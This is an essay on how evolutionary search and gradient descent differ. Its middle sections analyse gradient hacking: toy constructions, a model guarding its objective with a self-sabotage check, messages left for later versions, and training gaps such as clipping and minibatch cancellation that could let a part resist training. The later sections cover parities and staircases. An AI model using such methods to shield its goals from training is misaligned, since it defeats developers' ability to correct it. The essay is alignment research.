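Suppose a rare driving gene reaches 90% of the working sperm of male carriers and the usual 50% of the eggs of female carriers, and reduces the number of offspring of both sexes by a fraction s. Each copy then leaves on average (1 − s) · (0.9 + 0.5) copies in the next generation. This is more than one if s is below about 0.286, so the gene spreads while rare even if carriers have 28% fewer offspring.

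This kind of drive depends on close linkage. If crossover separated the genes for the poison from the genes for immunity, some sperm would carry the poison genes without the protection and disable themselves. In the t haplotype, an inverted section of chromosome largely prevents crossover and keeps these genes together. Ordinary crossover tends to break up such combinations because it repeatedly pairs each gene with different ones.

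Other driving genes use the mechanics of cell division. When a female produces an egg, only one of the four possible products becomes the egg, and the other three leave no descendants. In maize, some chromosomes have thickened regions called knobs, which can move those chromosomes toward the position that becomes the egg. Biologists have studied both systems in living organisms, so the evidence for drive is strong. But that evidence comes from a search with inheritance between generations, and gradient descent has no such inheritance.

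### Does Fisherian runaway count?

The peacock's tail may result from another kind of feedback. Suppose many peahens prefer males with long tails, perhaps because a long tail once indicated good health. Long-tailed males then have more offspring. Their sons tend to inherit the long tail and their daughters the preference, so the two spread together, even after the tail has become a burden. Biologists call this Fisherian runaway, after Ronald Fisher.

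Ryan Kidd's essay *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022) concludes that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking, because nothing directs the process toward an aim. Kidd does see a resemblance. A smaller tail would make a peacock more agile and save energy, but peahens' preference for large tails hides that advantage from selection, much as a gradient hacker might attach an artificial penalty to a change that would otherwise lower the loss. He also points out that Fisherian runaway relies on a preference shared across a population, while gradient descent doesn't use a population.

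Runaway sexual selection counts as manipulation in the broader sense that doesn't require intent. Peahens' preferences are part of the evaluation because they help decide which males reproduce, and those preferences are inherited. This can't happen in a conventional genetic algorithm, because the scoring function is outside the population. Such feedback could arise only where candidates help evaluate one another.

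## Arguments and small constructions: can part of a network shield itself from gradient descent?

Gradient descent trains a single network, so no part of it can spread by displacing rival candidates. A part could resist training only through the gradients of its own parameters. The AI researcher Leo Gao devised a thought experiment to show that a defense against a genetic algorithm can fail against gradient descent.

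### Two copies and a combiner

Gao's network contains two identical modules and a combiner, which passes on their output if they match and produces something useless if they differ. A random mutation is very unlikely to change both modules in the same way, so almost any mutation to either one ruins the output, and selection removes the mutant. Gradient descent, however, can change both modules in the same step.

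A version with one parameter per module, *a* and *b*, is easy to check. Let the loss be:

L = ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 100(a − b)²

The first term favors an average of 1, and the second penalizes any difference. At a = b = 0 the loss is 1. A mutation that raises *a* alone to 0.1 increases the loss to about 1.90, so a search that keeps only improvements rejects it. The slopes at the same starting point are:

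∂L/∂a = ((a + b)/2 − 1) + 200(a − b) = −1

∂L/∂b = ((a + b)/2 − 1) − 200(a − b) = −1

With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step moves both parameters to 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.81. The penalty adds nothing to either slope because it is flat where *a* and *b* are equal.

This overstates the contrast. Raising *a* alone also lowers the loss if the change is smaller than about 0.01, though never by more than 0.0025. A genetic algorithm can also mutate several parameters together. If it changes *a* and *b* independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% of the mutants improve on the original, compared with 4% if it changes only *a*. An encoding in which one gene sets both values would avoid the penalty. But random mutation does much worse when each module has thousands of parameters, because all of them would have to change in matching ways.

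Gradient descent can become unstable as soon as *a* and *b* differ slightly. The loss has a curvature of 400 in the direction that separates them, so each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 400 × the learning rate. The difference shrinks only if the learning rate is below 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier is −39, so a difference of one millionth grows to more than 2 in four steps and pushes the loss above 500. Rounding errors could produce a difference that small in a real network.

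Smaller steps avoid this but take longer. At a learning rate of 0.004, the difference shrinks by 40% per step, and the loss falls below 0.01 after about 575 steps. Without the penalty, a learning rate of 1 would bring the loss to zero in a single step. The combiner therefore slows changes to the modules by a factor of hundreds but doesn't block them. Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope, would reach the minimum in one step even with the penalty.

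### What the proof rules out

Gao's argument relies on a short proof from the discussion of *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a summary of attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand. Let C(x, y) be the combiner's output when the modules output x and y. Shielding both modules whenever they agree requires the slopes of C with respect to x and y to both be zero wherever x = y. Let g(x) = C(x, x), the output when both modules produce x. Changing x changes both inputs, so the slope of g is the sum of the two slopes of C, which is zero. That makes g constant, so the network's output is the same whatever value the modules agree on.

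The proof assumes that the combiner is continuous and has a slope everywhere except at a countable set of points. A staircase function breaks this assumption, since it is flat almost everywhere but still passes information through its jumps. The proof also covers only shielding at every shared value, so a combiner could still shield the modules at one particular value, much as *b* = 0 shielded *a* for a single step in the earlier two-parameter model.

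A commenter on Hubinger's essay *Gradient hacking* suggested a form of redundancy with no combiner. Suppose a network classifies pictures of cats and dogs, and either of two separate parts is enough to make it mistake a dog for a cat. One part falsely detects whiskers, and the other falsely detects a cat's eyes. Weakening only one of them changes almost nothing.

Let p and q be the strengths of the two pieces, from 0 to 1, and let the loss from the mistake be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The loss has slope 1 − q in p and slope 1 − p in q. At p = q = 1 both slopes are zero, so gradient descent would never change either strength, even though switching both pieces off would cut the loss from 1 to 0.

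Shielding is complete only if both strengths are exactly 1. If both start at 0.99, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 switches them off in 49 steps. If they start one millionth below 1, it takes 145 steps. The delay is much longer if each strength is a logistic function of its parameter, which flattens near 1. Starting from 0.99, a single piece then takes about 1,100 steps to fall to half strength, and the redundant pair takes about 52,000.

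The optimizer makes a large difference here. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, divides a running average of each slope by the square root of a running average of the slope's square. A tiny but consistent slope therefore moves a parameter at normal speed. With the same learning rate, Adam would bring the redundant pair to half strength in fewer than 50 steps.

### Five properties of ideal gradient descent

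Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, made the most systematic case against shielding in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). He considered supervised learning on examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and argued from five properties that a gradient hacker probably couldn't form or last long under ideal gradient descent.

The first is that gradient descent updates every parameter simultaneously, using that parameter's own slope. If part A of a network makes part B produce wrong outputs, a single training step can weaken A, A's inputs, the connection from A to B, B's sensitivity to A, and the effect of B's wrong outputs on the final answer. Millidge concluded that no part with a differentiable connection to the network can shield itself. This is too strong, because the redundant pair has such a connection and its slopes can still be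 zero or extremely small.

Real updates aren't fully independent either. Developers often clip gradients: if the vector of slopes is longer than a set limit, they scale every slope down by the same factor, which keeps the update's direction the same. With a limit of 1, slopes of 3 and 4 on two parameters become 0.6 and 0.8. If a third parameter has a slope of 1,000, the 3 shrinks to about 0.003. One part of a network can therefore slow the training of all the others by producing very large slopes.

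The second property is that each update follows the steepest downhill direction. Millidge contrasted this with genetic algorithms and other searches that accept any change that lowers the loss overall. Those searches can keep a harmful change when a larger benefit accompanies it. But Adam doesn't follow the steepest direction in the usual sense. Given steady slopes of 10 and 0.1, it moves both parameters by about the same amount, while plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far. Both parameters still move downhill, so a benefit from changing one doesn't help a harmful change to the other survive. Having a separate slope for each parameter therefore matters more for preventing such changes than following the steepest direction does.

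Third, ideal gradient descent is stateless, so a part can't bargain by raising the loss now in return for lowering it later. Most practical optimizers do keep a memory. NovelAI's *Fixes for Nesterov momentum in ML* gives the standard rule for momentum, in which v is a stored buffer, μ a decay factor and γ the learning rate:

new v = μ · old v + current slope

new parameter = old parameter − γ · new v

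With μ = 0.9, a slope of 1 that lasts for a single step moves the parameter by γ, then by 0.9γ, then by 0.81γ, and so on, for a total of 10γ. Adam's memory of squared slopes lasts longer. At a common setting, one slope of 1,000 among slopes of 1 cuts the parameter's later updates to about a thirtieth of their usual size, and they take about 1,400 steps to double from there. Clipping would prevent most such spikes. A part's past slopes therefore affect its later training, but neither memory records whether the loss later fell, so a later fall in the loss still can't make up for an earlier rise.

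The last two properties, that gradient descent is first-order and infinitesimal, both concern tripwires. The slopes measure the effect of a vanishingly small change to each parameter. They don't reflect interactions between changes or a sudden rise in loss a short distance away, so a tripwire can't prevent the update that sets it off. Millidge expected gradient descent to set off the tripwire and then remove the consequences.

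The first half of this is right for a sharp tripwire, as long as training hasn't reached it. The second half depends on the shape of the failure. Suppose the loss falls steadily as a parameter x rises, but jumps by 10 once x passes 1. The slope is the same on both sides of the jump, so training carries x past 1 and keeps increasing it. The gradient pushes neither x back nor the network toward removing the failure. If the cliff is steep but smooth, practical training can respond to it, but only after a finite step lands on its side, where the enormous slope throws the parameter back. This happens in Gao's example at a learning rate of 0.1.

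### Why a useless parameter can't hitchhike

A parameter with no effect on the loss has a slope of exactly zero, so it gets no credit for improvements that other parameters make. Gradient descent therefore lacks the first condition behind hitchhiking in the Royal Road experiments, which was a single score for the whole string. A harmful parameter has its own slope, which pushes it toward doing less harm even if every parameter around it is useful.

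Many training methods also include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a parameter with no effect on the loss shrinks by half in about 6,900 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its value, so in neither case does it gain ground over time as a hitchhiking bit does when it becomes more common in a population.

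But the loss is measured only on the training examples. A part that acts only on inputs missing from those examples also has zero slopes, so training neither strengthens nor directly corrects it. Similarly, the faulty branch in the evolved squaring program did nothing on the four test inputs. The argument also applies to parameters, not to behaviors. If a parameter affects two behaviors, an update that improves one may also change the other.

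### Can a model guard its own objective?

People who think gradient hacking is possible generally mean something more active than a useless part surviving training. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture as an agent inside a larger network that intentionally changes the network's loss landscape. It treats the training objective as a function, with the training data built in, that assigns a loss to every possible setting of the parameters. In supervised training that function is fixed in advance, so a network can't change it. A gradient hacker would instead need to be at a point in the landscape from which gradient descent moves the parameters where its objective requires.

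Hubinger's proposed check, which makes the model fail if its objective changes, is an attempt to describe such a position. In a simple version, let x measure how far training has moved the model's objective, and suppose the training task favors x = 1. The check adds a penalty of strength c:

L = (x − 1)² + c·x²

If c stays at 1, x settles at 0.5 and the check prevents half of the change. But the loss also stays at 0.5, and its slope with respect to c is x², or 0.25, so training weakens the check. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values that favor the check, x = 0 and c = 1, the check disappears in about 30 steps. x then moves to 1.

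Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised this problem without the algebra. A check that fails sharply at a threshold doesn't affect the gradient until training reaches the threshold, and finite steps will eventually cross it. A check that fails gradually can hold the objective in place, but only by making the model perform slightly worse all the time. This loss steadily pushes training to reduce either the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice changes. Ngo therefore doubted that a model could protect itself with a threat it never has to carry out.

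Hubinger replied that he was mainly worried about a deceptive model whose training loss is already close to perfect. Such a model only has to resist random drift and the general tendencies of the training method, not pressure from the task. The same equation supports his argument in that case. If the task no longer pushes x in either direction, the loss is just c·x². At x = 0, the check adds nothing to the loss and the slope on c is zero. If noise moves x away from zero, the slope on x pushes it back.

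Even then the check isn't permanent. Whenever x drifts from zero, the slope on c is slightly positive. If noise keeps x about 0.01 away from zero, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers c by 0.00001 per step, so removing a check of strength 1 would take about 100,000 steps. Weight decay could remove it sooner. Ngo objected that the near-perfect case may not matter much, because developers can keep setting harder tasks and the real world is too complex for a model to handle perfectly. So the disagreement is partly about what training will look like, which we can't determine from the equation.

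Ngo also argued that an intelligent model might do better than a fixed check, because if many slightly different versions of the model would all decide to resist training, small changes to its parameters wouldn't remove the decision. Training would first have to reach a whole region of such models, since a model that had only just begun to resist would still be close to versions that didn't, and training could push it back. Ngo suggested that such a model might avoid this by leaving messages for its later versions, if its environment preserved them. Similarly, in Hubinger's essay the model writes down a commitment and has a general policy of following any commitments it finds.

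By 2023, Hubinger thought gradient hacking would probably be quite difficult, because the model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its parameters would affect its own thinking. He made exceptions for models that have a database for recording commitments or can edit their own weights.

### Gaps in practical training

Millidge listed several ways practical training differs from the ideal that might give a gradient hacker an opportunity. One is gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update and so could keep a harmful part in place for a long time if its weights are very large. With gradients clipped to 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need at least a million steps to bring a weight of 1,000 down to zero.

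With minibatching, each update uses the average slope over a small sample of the training examples. A part might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that the slopes on its parameters cancel. For example, a sample of two examples with slopes of 2 and −2 produces no update. But if the slopes cancel over the whole dataset, training on all of it at once would also leave the parameter unchanged. If they don't, they would have to cancel within each random sample to protect the part.

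Regions where the loss is flat, as with the redundant pair, or badly shaped, as with Gao's combiner, can also preserve a part, possibly for an entire training run. The last way to shield a part from within the network is an operation that blocks gradients, such as a step function or a "stop-gradient" instruction that developers have built into the architecture.

Most of these ways of shielding would leave signs that developers could look for. Developers know where they have placed operations that block gradients, and they can record which updates get clipped and estimate the curvature of the loss. Millidge thought that only cancellation within minibatches would be hard to detect. For badly shaped regions of the loss, he recommended a better optimizer, since optimizers that take curvature into account make it harder for a self-shielding part to survive.

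The largest gap lies outside the optimizer. If a model's outputs affect its later training data, as they do in reinforcement learning, the model can influence training without blocking any gradients. Fiora Starlight's *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) concerns a possible case of this in one of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't bear on Millidge's claim about supervised learning.

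### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes the most detailed attempt. The participants imagined a network with an honest part, which does the training task, and a malicious part, which has a different task. The worse the malicious part did at its task, the more an enforcement mechanism would spoil the honest part's output. Gradient descent could then reduce the loss by training the malicious part. For instance, if the network were being trained to classify scientific papers, the malicious part's task might be to predict each paper's abstract from its body, which would teach it to summarize.

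However, gradient descent has easier ways to reduce the loss. Suppose the malicious part outputs y, its target is t, and the mechanism adds w(y − t)² to the loss, where w is the enforcement strength. If y starts at 0 and t at 1, the slopes on y and t are equal and opposite, so the two move toward each other at the same rate and meet at 0.5, half the original target. Gradient descent also lowers w, because the slope on w is positive. With very small steps, w falls from 1 to about 0.87 by the time y and t meet. If w starts at 0.25, it reaches zero while 87% of the gap remains.

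The designers therefore had to protect the target and the enforcement mechanism from training. They couldn't block gradients at the enforcement mechanism, because the malicious part's gradients have to pass through it. They considered using a staircase function to protect the target but doubted that a network could easily learn one or keep it stable. They also considered rounding errors and a modified attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. None of these gave them a good example, and they found no proof that an example couldn't exist.

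A commenter on *Gradient hacking* reported a simpler experiment. The commenter tried to train a network to recognize handwritten digits correctly except for one, such as reading a 3 as an 8, while keeping the gradient on that digit at zero. If this had worked, further training on correct labels would have left the error in place, but it fixed the error. The commenter hadn't tried very hard to make it work and was recalling the details from a year and a half earlier.

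Millidge also spent a reasonable amount of time trying to build toy gradient hackers and failed, though he acknowledged that this might reflect his own lack of creativity. A few people's failures are some evidence that no simple design works. They are much weaker evidence against designs that a more capable searcher could find, or against arrangements too complicated for anyone to set by hand. A successful construction would prove that a network can contain a part that survives training, but developers would still need to know whether ordinary training ever produces one.

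Research on tamper resistance aims to make a model's safety properties hard to remove by further training. It offers a more demanding test because it uses optimization instead of hand design. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses this research to examine whether a model could hide a dangerous ability from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) meant to reveal it. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly simulates such fine-tuning and adjusts the model's parameters to withstand it, but several hundred steps of real fine-tuning can still consistently undo the protection.

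A model's behavior during fine-tuning follows from its starting parameters and the data, so a successful gradient hacker would be a particular setting of those parameters. TAR searches for resistant settings directly, with full control over the optimizer and the data, and doesn't find any that last. A model that could act only through its own outputs and internal activity would have fewer options than TAR's designers. The argument is persuasive for models of roughly human ability, but it depends on how good current methods are. The essay concedes that these methods will probably improve, and that a resistant part might form earlier in training than most of them operate. It also leaves open whether earlier reinforcement learning could put a model into a state that supervised training can't easily change.

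Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) also says these techniques seem "quite hard to pull off," but suggests that researchers could test parts of the required ability separately. They could give a model access to its own weights, or another model's, and ask it to change them so that a given kind of training produced a chosen result. Direct access removes one of the main obstacles, so success would show only that the model could plan such a change.

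*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes ruling out gradient hacking by testing whether a model has the abilities that gradient hacking would probably require. These include reasoning through many steps without writing them down and evading tools that inspect the model's internal activity. A model that lacked these abilities would be very unlikely to manipulate its own gradients. The proposal includes no reliable test for models that have them. The paper discusses asking a model to control the exact probabilities of its outputs or to resist fine-tuning, but a model could deliberately fail either test.

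## Theory of gradient learning on misleading landscapes

Gradient descent can miss a better solution even when no part of the network resists training, because the slopes can lead away from it. A simple test is the four-bit trap function, which scores 3 − u for a string with u ones, except that 1111 scores 4. It can lead a genetic algorithm to 0000, which scores 3.

### The trap function under a gradient method

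A gradient method needs quantities that it can change by small amounts, but a bit is either 0 or 1. The usual solution is to train the probability that each bit is 1 and to maximize the expected score of the strings those probabilities produce. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) points out that when the expected score is as high as possible, every string that can occur is a best string. Following the gradient may still lead away from those strings.

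Suppose all four bits have the same probability p of being 1. The formula 3 − u then averages 3 − 4p. The string 1111 appears with probability p⁴ and scores 4 where the formula would give −1, which adds 5p⁴:

expected score = 3 − 4p + 5p⁴

slope = −4 + 20p³

At p = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so the method lowers p. If p starts anywhere below about 0.585, the method ends at 0000. A genetic algorithm whose bits are independent has the same threshold.

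This slope comes from the schema averages. If each bit has its own probability of being 1, the slope for one bit is the expected score when that bit is 1 minus the expected score when it is 0. At p = 0.5 all 16 strings are equally likely, so these are the averages of 1\*\*\* and 0\*\*\*, and the slope is 1.125 − 1.5 = −0.375. The slopes for the four bits add up to −1.5. At other values of p, the slope is the difference between averages over the strings the method currently produces, and Grefenstette said selection responds to these averages.

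A genetic algorithm with independent bits makes almost the same change to p. Under fitness-proportionate selection, Price's equation gives the change in p as p(1 − p) times the slope for one bit, divided by the mean score. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 × (−0.375)/1.3125, or about −0.07. After one generation, p has fallen to 0.43 and the mean score has risen from 1.31 to 1.45.

Such a rescaled slope is called a natural gradient. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) describes natural selection in general as moving a population along one. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto, 2012) proves that natural-gradient updates with fitness-proportional selection improve expected fitness over time. On the trap, this improvement leads to the wrong string.

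*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) shows that the compact genetic algorithm also takes natural-gradient steps on bit probabilities. The algorithm draws two strings and moves each probability toward the winner's bit. It would do no better if 1111 scored 400, because it uses only the order of the two scores. Over all pairs drawn at p = 0.5, wins by the string with fewer ones shift the probabilities more than three times as far as wins by 1111.

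Milder deception may not mislead these methods. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (2019) cites a case in which UMDA, which also keeps one frequency per bit, gets stuck on five-bit traps. But *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) argues that the same algorithm copes well with DeceptiveLeadingBlocks. In that function's two-bit blocks, 00 scores 1, 11 scores 2 and the mixed pairs score 0. If each bit is 1 with probability p, the expected score of the block being solved is (1 − p)² + 2p². Its slope is positive whenever p is above one-third, so following the slope from p = 0.5 leads to 11.

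A gradient method can also escape the four-bit trap if each of the 16 strings has its own parameter and the softmax function converts these parameters into probabilities. When all strings start equally likely, the slope is 0.168 for 1111 and 0.105 for 0000, so the best string gains probability fastest. This corresponds to a genetic algorithm in which crossover never separates the four bits.

The drawback is that treating a 40-bit string as a whole would take about a trillion parameters. In *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems*, Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a broad class of problems including the traveling salesman problem, there are models that can represent good solutions with a manageable number of parameters and have no bad stopping points. Whether a gradient method escapes a trap therefore depends heavily on which combinations its parameters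 can represent.

### Parities give almost no signal

In supervised training, a network has to reproduce a function from examples, not find the string with the highest score. The standard hard case is a parity, which is the product of a fixed subset of the inputs when each input is 1 or −1. The product is 1 if an even number of those inputs are negative and −1 if an odd number are.

Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂. The two agree only when x₃ is 1, which is half the time, so the guess does no better than chance. The same is true of every wrong subset, even one missing a single input. A parity like this is a single Walsh term, so its small schemata all have the same average fitness, as in the Tanese functions. It therefore gives a learner hardly any slope to follow, unlike the trap, whose slopes point the wrong way.

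In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on parities of randomly chosen subsets of d inputs. At around 30 inputs, the networks did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. The researchers also proved that the part of the expected gradient that depends on the target has a variance of at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters and 2^d is about a billion for 30 inputs. The bound holds for any network architecture, so a larger network doesn't remove the problem.

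This is strong evidence that gradient training fails on such targets, but *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that it isn't a proof for stochastic gradient descent, which uses minibatches. The bound applies to the average gradient, but gradients on individual examples contain enough information for a suitable algorithm to reconstruct the parity.

Networks can learn parities that depend on only a few inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four inputs out of as many as 30. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

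The networks weren't searching at random. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but a million trials produced no such early successes. Barak and colleagues found the signal by analyzing a single neuron that gives every input the same weight and switches on when most inputs are positive. Because it responds to all the inputs, its state correlates slightly with many products of inputs, and more strongly with the smaller ones. If k inputs are relevant, the slope on a relevant weight depends on a product of k − 1 inputs, and the slope on an irrelevant weight on a product of k + 1. For 31 inputs, their formula gives these sizes:

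| Relevant inputs | Slope on a relevant weight | Slope on an irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 |
| 6 | 0.00028 | 0.000055 |
| 16 | 0.0000032 | 0.0000032 |

Training can gradually strengthen the right weights when few inputs are relevant. But when 16 are relevant, about half the total as in a typical random parity, the slopes are tiny and no longer differ in size.

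The sudden fall in error comes at the end of a steady process. In an idealized network that Barak and colleagues analyzed, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If four weights all start at 0.1, they take 37.5 units of time to reach 0.2 but only another 12 to reach 1.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that this difficulty can arise even when no local minima obstruct learning. It proves that none do when one type of model learns a parity of all n inputs. A downhill path leads out of a halfway-learned state, but any such path has order at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to that power. With 30 inputs, moving the first 0.1 along the path might lower the loss by about 10⁻¹⁵.

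### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the product of ten inputs with a staircase that ends in the same product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

With 30 inputs in total, the same five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone. It learned the staircase's terms from shortest to longest. The paper also proves that networks can learn such functions in polynomial time, although the proof uses an unusual procedure that trains one neuron at a time.

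A model with two parameters shows how one term reveals the next. Let its output be a·x₁ + ab·x₁x₂ and the target x₁ + x₁x₂. Averaged over all inputs, half the squared error is:

L = ½(a − 1)² + ½(ab − 1)²

At a = b = 0, the slope is −1 for *a* and zero for *b*, so only *a* moves at first. If *a* reaches 1 while *b* is still zero, the slope for *b* becomes −1. But if the target is x₁x₂ alone, both slopes are zero at the start, and training can't begin without some noise.

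Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, d. The function's terms must have an order in which each adds at most one new input. This condition is necessary in their setting and nearly sufficient, with exceptions for certain symmetric functions.

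Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger steps. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, using the order of terms that makes this number smallest. They conjectured that training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. For 100 inputs, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
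|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. In a simulation with ordinary training, the error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned to use each new group of inputs.

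Later work examines what ends a plateau. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that training first learns the directions with large gradients and, once those gradients shrink, follows directions in which the loss curves downward. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) gives a small example in which the target is the sum of two neurons. The network first learns the direction midway between them, which has leap 1, and then the direction that separates them, which has leap 2 and a weaker signal.

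*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that two-layer networks can learn a broad class of targets from nearly the fewest examples possible. It leaves open whether the result extends to targets with a staircase structure. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes staircases to functions in which a new term can combine several earlier ones.

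Developers can also supply the missing steps themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several images of sloping lines and asked for the parity of the number that sloped one way, meaning whether it was even or odd. Networks that also received a label for each image learned much faster than those given only the final answer, and the gap grew rapidly with the number of images. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyzes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that computes a parity one step at a time. For each step, the training update strengthens the two correct inputs and weakens the other raw inputs, so one update can teach all the steps.

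### Staircases and building blocks

Learning a staircase resembles the process that the building-block hypothesis describes. Researchers have proved that this process works for staircases, at least in simplified settings. It needs no crossover, because the same network that learned the shorter terms builds the longer ones from them.

Intermediate rewards had the opposite effect in the Royal Road experiments, because strings that earned them displaced others. In a staircase, the x₁ term contributes separately to the average squared error, so the network keeps it while learning the next term.

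The intermediate terms must also be large enough to detect. The 2021 proof assumes that every nonzero coefficient lies between 1/M and M, and the training time grows with M. The Royal Road function R1 has leap 1, because each block contributes a term for every subset of its eight bits. But each of these terms has a coefficient of only 1/32, even though a complete block is worth 8 points.

The trap function has leap 1 too, since all of its Walsh coefficients are nonzero. A network trained to predict the trap's scores should therefore learn quickly, unless the trap's symmetry makes it one of the exceptions. The single-bit terms that favor zeros are part of the function, so learning them does no harm. They mislead only a search that uses them to find the best string, so results about learning a function don't show that a gradient method can maximize it.

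### Gradient starvation

In a staircase, learning one feature of the input helps training find the next, but learning a feature can also reduce the signal for others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this second effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

The cause is the loss function that developers commonly use to train classifiers. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the network favors the correct class and grows with its confidence. Every slope from that example includes the factor 1/(1 + e^m):

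| Margin | Factor |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

Once one feature has raised an example's margin to 4, every other feature gets about 1/28 as much signal from that example as it did at margin 0.

For instance, suppose every example contains two features that both indicate the correct class, one with a value of 1 and the other 0.1. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the margin reaches 4 after about 570 steps. The weak feature contributes only 0.04 of that, compared with about 0.27 if it had been the only feature for the same number of steps.

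Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, at the end of training, strengthening one feature can reduce the network's response to another. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly and two features that partly overlap across examples. As a remedy, they proposed spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights.

One test of spectral decoupling used photographs of celebrities, and the task was to distinguish blond from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. Spectral decoupling raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. This version of the method had four settings to tune, so the improvement doesn't come from a single fixed penalty.

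Another test used handwritten digits whose color usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in testing. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. This result is weaker evidence of starvation, because color predicted about 85% of the training labels while shape could predict at most 75%. A classifier that had learned both features perfectly would still do best in training by following color whenever the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to choose the method's settings.

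Starvation resembles the Royal Road runs in which the spread of one block delayed the discovery of the next, because early success slows later progress in both. But a second block in R1 is still worth as much as the first, although it has become harder to find. A starved feature has lost most of its value to training, because the network already correctly classifies the examples that have the first feature. Any examples that lack the first feature keep a factor near 0.5 and continue to train the second.

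Starvation also doesn't spread useless material or make parts of the network more alike. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) finds the opposite effect, in which training pushes apart two hidden units that respond to similar features.

Gradient starvation is training manipulation in the broad sense, because what the network has already learned affects how it learns other features. But it does not specially protect the first feature learned. The small factor also shrinks that feature's slopes, so examples the network already classifies confidently produce only small updates to any of its weights.

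### When evolution approximates gradient descent

Evolutionary search is most like gradient descent when its mutations are very small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a search that keeps a single network and, at each step, adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to each parameter. The search accepts the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it accepts the change with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β makes it less likely to accept a given rise.

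For one parameter, half of the proposed changes go uphill. The search rejects an uphill change of size ε with a probability of about β × slope × ε. Rejecting some uphill changes while accepting all the downhill ones produces an average movement per step of:

−(βσ²/2) × slope

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. With β = 10, σ = 0.01 and a slope of 1, the parameter moves downhill by 0.0005 per step on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The total downhill movement grows faster than the accumulated noise and exceeds it after about 400 steps.

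If the search never accepts a higher loss, it still moves downhill on average, but its speed no longer depends on the size of the slope. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 runs closely followed gradient descent, although individual runs varied. They also showed that the search no longer matches gradient descent when mutations are too large.

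Hitchhiking almost disappears in this limit. A useless parameter can still change in the same mutation as a useful one, because the search scores the network only as a whole. But the useless changes are equally likely to go in either direction, so over many steps they produce random drift rather than the steady spread of particular zeros seen in the Royal Road experiments.

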